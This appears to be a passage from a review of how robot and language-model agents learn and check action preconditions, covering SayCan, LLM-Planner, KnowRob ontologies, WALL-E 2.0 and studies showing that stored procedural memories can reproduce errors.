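Affordances clearly helped the two language models but hardly changed the other agents' scores. About 90% of RoBERTa's gain came from two of the ten tasks, and some of the gain may be due to the extra training. Chhikara and colleagues report improvements in 34 of the 40 combinations of agent and task, but that figure is based on the best of three versions for each combination. Affordances alone helped in 25 combinations and hurt in 13.

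The content of the knowledge seems to explain some of these differences. Swift's score on the circuit task rose from 14.6 to 16.6 with either type of knowledge and to 51.6 with both. On tasks about the lives of animals, ConceptNet supplied facts about what animals can do, such as bark and guard for dogs, but these don't indicate how long a dog lives. On one biology task, Swift's score fell from 45.2 to 40.2 with affordances and to 12.4 with a memory of its last ten actions, including the mistakes.

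How the affordances were added also mattered. KG-A2C did best on three test tasks when they went into its existing graph. Adding them as text or through a separate encoder lowered its scores, possibly because they interfered with the other inputs.

A text game leaves out much of what makes a real kitchen difficult. It names the objects, so the agent doesn't have to recognise a pan or notice a small flame behind it. It has no awkward grips or narrow gaps. ScienceWorld also gives agents the set of currently valid actions, so they don't have to check some of the preconditions themselves. Good results in such a game show that an agent can use knowledge about objects, but not that it could apply that knowledge to a camera image.

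### Checking a plan against the robot and the room

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, addressed the feasibility of plans with SayCan, a system for a real robot in an office kitchen. The robot has a list of skills, such as "find a sponge", and for every skill a value function, a trained estimate of how likely the skill is to succeed in the present situation. A language model estimates how useful the skill would be for the request, and SayCan multiplies the two:

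$$\text{score}(\text{skill})=p(\text{skill}\mid\text{request, steps so far})\times p(\text{success}\mid\text{skill, present situation})$$

Suppose someone has spilled a drink and no sponge is in view. The language model might score "pick up the sponge" at 0.6 and "find a sponge" at 0.3, while the value functions score them at 0.05 and 0.9 (invented numbers). Multiplying the scores gives 0.03 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first. It then adds this step to the plan and scores all the skills again.

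On 101 requests in a copy of the kitchen, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills 84% of the time and completed the task 74% of the time. Without the value functions, the share of correct plans fell to 67%. The difference was largest for requests that tested awareness of the current situation, such as when the robot was already holding the object. SayCan planned correctly for 64% of these requests with the value functions and 18% without them. In the real kitchen, the robot completed 60% of all tasks.

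A value function replaces a written list of preconditions with experience, but it estimates only whether the robot can carry out a skill. During training, a skill counted as successful if the robot had done what the command said, so lifting a hot pan could get a high score. The language model has to judge whether the robot should lift it.

*LLM-Planner* (Song, Sadler and colleagues, 2022) uses what the agent observes to revise its plan. GPT-3 first writes a complete list of subgoals, and the agent starts to carry them out. If an action fails or a subgoal takes too long, GPT-3 is given a list of the objects seen so far and writes a new plan. An agent that can't find a potato but has seen a fridge may then get a plan to look in the fridge.

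Song and colleagues tested this on ALFRED, a set of tasks in simulated homes. When LLM-Planner received only the goal, it completed 11.6% of the tasks with a fixed plan and 13.4% with re-planning, in homes that weren't in the training data. A system trained on about 21,000 examples reached 20.3%, but LLM-Planner used 100. When the agents also received step-by-step instructions, LLM-Planner completed 15.4% and SayCan 9.9%, even though SayCan had a full list of the objects in the home.

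GPT-3's prompt also contained nine solved tasks, in effect a small store of procedures, which a program chose for their similarity to the new task. When Song and colleagues chose the examples at random instead, the share of exactly correct plans fell from 40.6% to 17.5%. The prompt's format stayed the same, so this is fairly good evidence that the content of the retrieved procedures mattered.

### Plans and facts that engineers write

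Robot ontologies are knowledge bases in which engineers define kinds of things, their properties and the relations between them. KnowRob is the best-known example for household robots, and *Towards a Framework for Visual Intelligence in Service Robotics* (2020) describes it as the most comprehensive knowledge base for robots at the time. *RoboSherlock* (2019) explains that KnowRob's most general concepts come from OpenCyc, a public version of Cyc. Engineers extended these concepts to cover everyday handling of objects and linked them to what the robot's vision software can detect.

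*The CRAM Cognitive Architecture for Robot Manipulation in Everyday Activities* (Beetz, Kazhoyan and Vernon, 2023) describes how a robot uses such knowledge. The robot has a general plan for each type of action, such as fetching or pouring. A plan for fetching leaves open where the object is, how to grip it and where to stand. The robot fills these gaps while it works by querying its knowledge base, looking at the scene and trying out movements in a simulation. From the knowledge base, it might learn that tableware for a meal should be clean and that clean tableware is usually in a cupboard. To pour from a pot, it may have to infer that it needs both hands.

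The three systems have different strengths:

| System | Coverage | What people can check | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan | Requests in ordinary language, within the robot's skills | The scores of each possible step | A new skill needs training, a value function and an example |
| LLM-Planner | Tasks that eight kinds of action can express | The subgoals and the list of observed objects | A few solved tasks, plus a working object detector |
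| CRAM with KnowRob | Whatever engineers have modelled | The facts, the rules and the plan | People have to extend and correct the knowledge |

An ontology allows the most thorough checks. *Ontological foundations for contrastive explanatory narration of robot plans* (2025) describes rules for comparing two plans in KnowRob and explaining how they differ. The rules are written in Prolog, a language for logical inference, so an engineer can trace a conclusion back to the facts behind it. SayCan's scores show which step was chosen, but not why the language model gave it a high score.

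Coverage is the main weakness of ontologies. *Reasoning Systems for Semantic Navigation in Mobile Robots* (2026) describes a KnowRob-based system whose first tests used an ontology with three types of room and four uses for objects. Even a large ontology may contain little about procedures. In *Autonomy in the Age of Knowledge Graphs*, Calbimonte, Ciortea and colleagues (2023) point out that knowing what exists and how things are related usually isn't enough for an agent to decide what to do next. They want knowledge graphs to contain more procedures, and they expect that people and machines will have to maintain large graphs together.

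In *LLMs as Knowledge Workers*, Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues (2026) describe an ontology for understanding language that has about 9,000 concepts after three decades, which gives an idea of the work involved. They now have a language model propose new entries, check them against the existing ones and flag contradictions for people to review. In a first experiment, the model worked through nine sentences of instructions for replacing a fuse on a ship, which contained six unknown words and two missing word senses. The model also performed the checks that a separate program could do, so the experiment doesn't yet show that those checks are reliable.

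### Rules from the agent's own mistakes

An agent can also learn preconditions by trying things out. In *WALL-E 2.0* by Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), a language model predicts whether each action will succeed, and a program compares the predictions with what happens. The language model then proposes rules that would explain the results, for example that making a tool fails if no table is nearby. It turns the rules into short pieces of code, which check each proposed action before the agent acts and can overrule the language model's prediction.

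To keep the collection small, the program selects at most *l* rules that together correct as many wrong predictions as possible:

$$R^*=\arg\max_{R\subseteq\mathcal{R},\;|R|\le l}\;\Bigl|\bigcup_{r\in R}D_r\Bigr|$$

Here ℛ is the set of all proposed rules, and *D*ᵣ is the set of wrong predictions that rule *r* corrects. If "opening anything takes an empty hand" corrects six errors and "opening a cupboard takes an empty hand" corrects four of those six, the program keeps only the general rule. But the formula doesn't penalise a rule for making correct predictions wrong, and the general rule would also stop the robot from pushing open a swing door with the pan in its hand.

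Zhou and colleagues tested the method in Mars, a survival game whose rules can contradict common sense. In some versions, cows shoot arrows at the player. The agent's average reward over eight versions was 6.7, compared with 5.5 for an agent whose learned rules were in ordinary language and 4.2 for one that reused successful plans. When the game changed in three respects at once, the reward was only 1.3.

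In the ablations, the reward fell by 24% when the agent had only the action rules, without its graphs of requirements and places, and by 34% when it had only the graphs. The second ablation not only removed the rules but also changed how the agent used the graphs, which were now supplied in the prompt and could no longer override the model's choices.

On ALFWorld, a text version of household tasks like those in ALFRED, the agent succeeded in 98% of cases after four rounds of learning, compared with 74% for a simpler agent that alternates between reasoning and acting, and 91% for people. ALFWorld reveals little about preconditions because the reply to every impossible action is "Nothing happens." In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent needed about 16% fewer actions on ALFWorld than a comparison agent. Its individual actions were no more likely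 to meet their preconditions, but it recovered more often after a mistake.

### When stored procedures cause errors

Other systems store whole procedures. *Learning Hierarchical Procedural Memory for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a program that condensed 2,851 ALFWorld runs into about 187 procedures and discarded the original records. In *Memp*, Fang, Liang and colleagues (2025) stored both detailed instructions and general scripts, and kept correcting or removing them. Their agents became more successful as the store improved, and procedures from a stronger model also helped a weaker one. General procedures can be easier to reuse. In *A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents* (2025), searches for relevant procedures worked more consistently with unfamiliar objects when summaries left out object names.

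But leaving out details can remove the condition that made a procedure work. Suppose a robot has put away a pan on several mornings and concludes that a pan on the stove is ready for the cupboard. The rule omits that the stove had been off for hours. The robot follows it the next morning, the pan happens to be cool, and the robot records another success. Even if someone then deletes the rule, the robot arrives at it again when it later summarises its records.

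Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this cycle "error reproduction". Their method keeps records of past runs, writes new advice for a task when this seems useful, and discards the advice afterwards. Averaged over three tests and three language models, it succeeded in 59.9% of tasks, compared with 53.5% for agents that stored only records, 49.0% for agents that stored only lessons drawn from past runs, and 49.3% for agents that stored both.

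The most direct evidence comes from two versions of the method that differ only in how they handle the advice after it is used. WebShop is a simulated online shop.

| Language model | Test | Advice discarded | Advice stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout | WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

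Storing the advice did harm in all four cases, and much more with the weaker model. ExpeL, an earlier method that stores general rules, also affected models differently. On ALFWorld, it raised Qwen's success rate from 70.4% to 88.0% but lowered Llama's from 29.3% to 7.2%. These figures show that stored lessons can do harm, but not that the harm comes from reproducing errors. To trace the cycle, Wang and colleagues labelled lessons as faulty if they tended to be followed by failures, but this correlation doesn't prove that the lessons caused the failures.

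Raw records can also cause errors. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports that a driving agent repeated errors from stored runs that it used as examples, then stored the new errors too. The agent did better when its own runs were replaced with correct ones.

Even a correct procedure can do damage in the wrong situation. *SHIELDA* (2025) distinguishes outdated memories from valid ones applied out of context. For example, one navigation agent violated safety rules in a city after reusing a memory from a driving task meant only for simulation. *Knowledge-driven Reasoning for Mobile Agentic AI* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) recommends a quick check that a procedure's assumptions hold before the agent commits to it. It also warns against supplying too much knowledge at once, because conflicting hints can cause errors.

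A rule about whether an action will succeed makes a definite prediction that the agent can compare with what happens, whereas general advice such as "deal with the stove first" is much harder to test. This may explain why *WALL-E 2.0* had good results and stored advice had poor ones. It also suggests storing preconditions as rules and writing broader advice anew for each task, though nobody seems to have compared the two under the same conditions.

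Rules learned from failed actions cover only what the agent's surroundings prevent, so they can miss dangers in a kitchen. A closed cupboard stops the robot, which can then learn to open it first. But nothing stops the robot from putting a hot pan on a wooden shelf, and a simulator that doesn't model burning would record a success. Unless the language model already accounts for the danger, a person has to add the rule that the pan must be cool.
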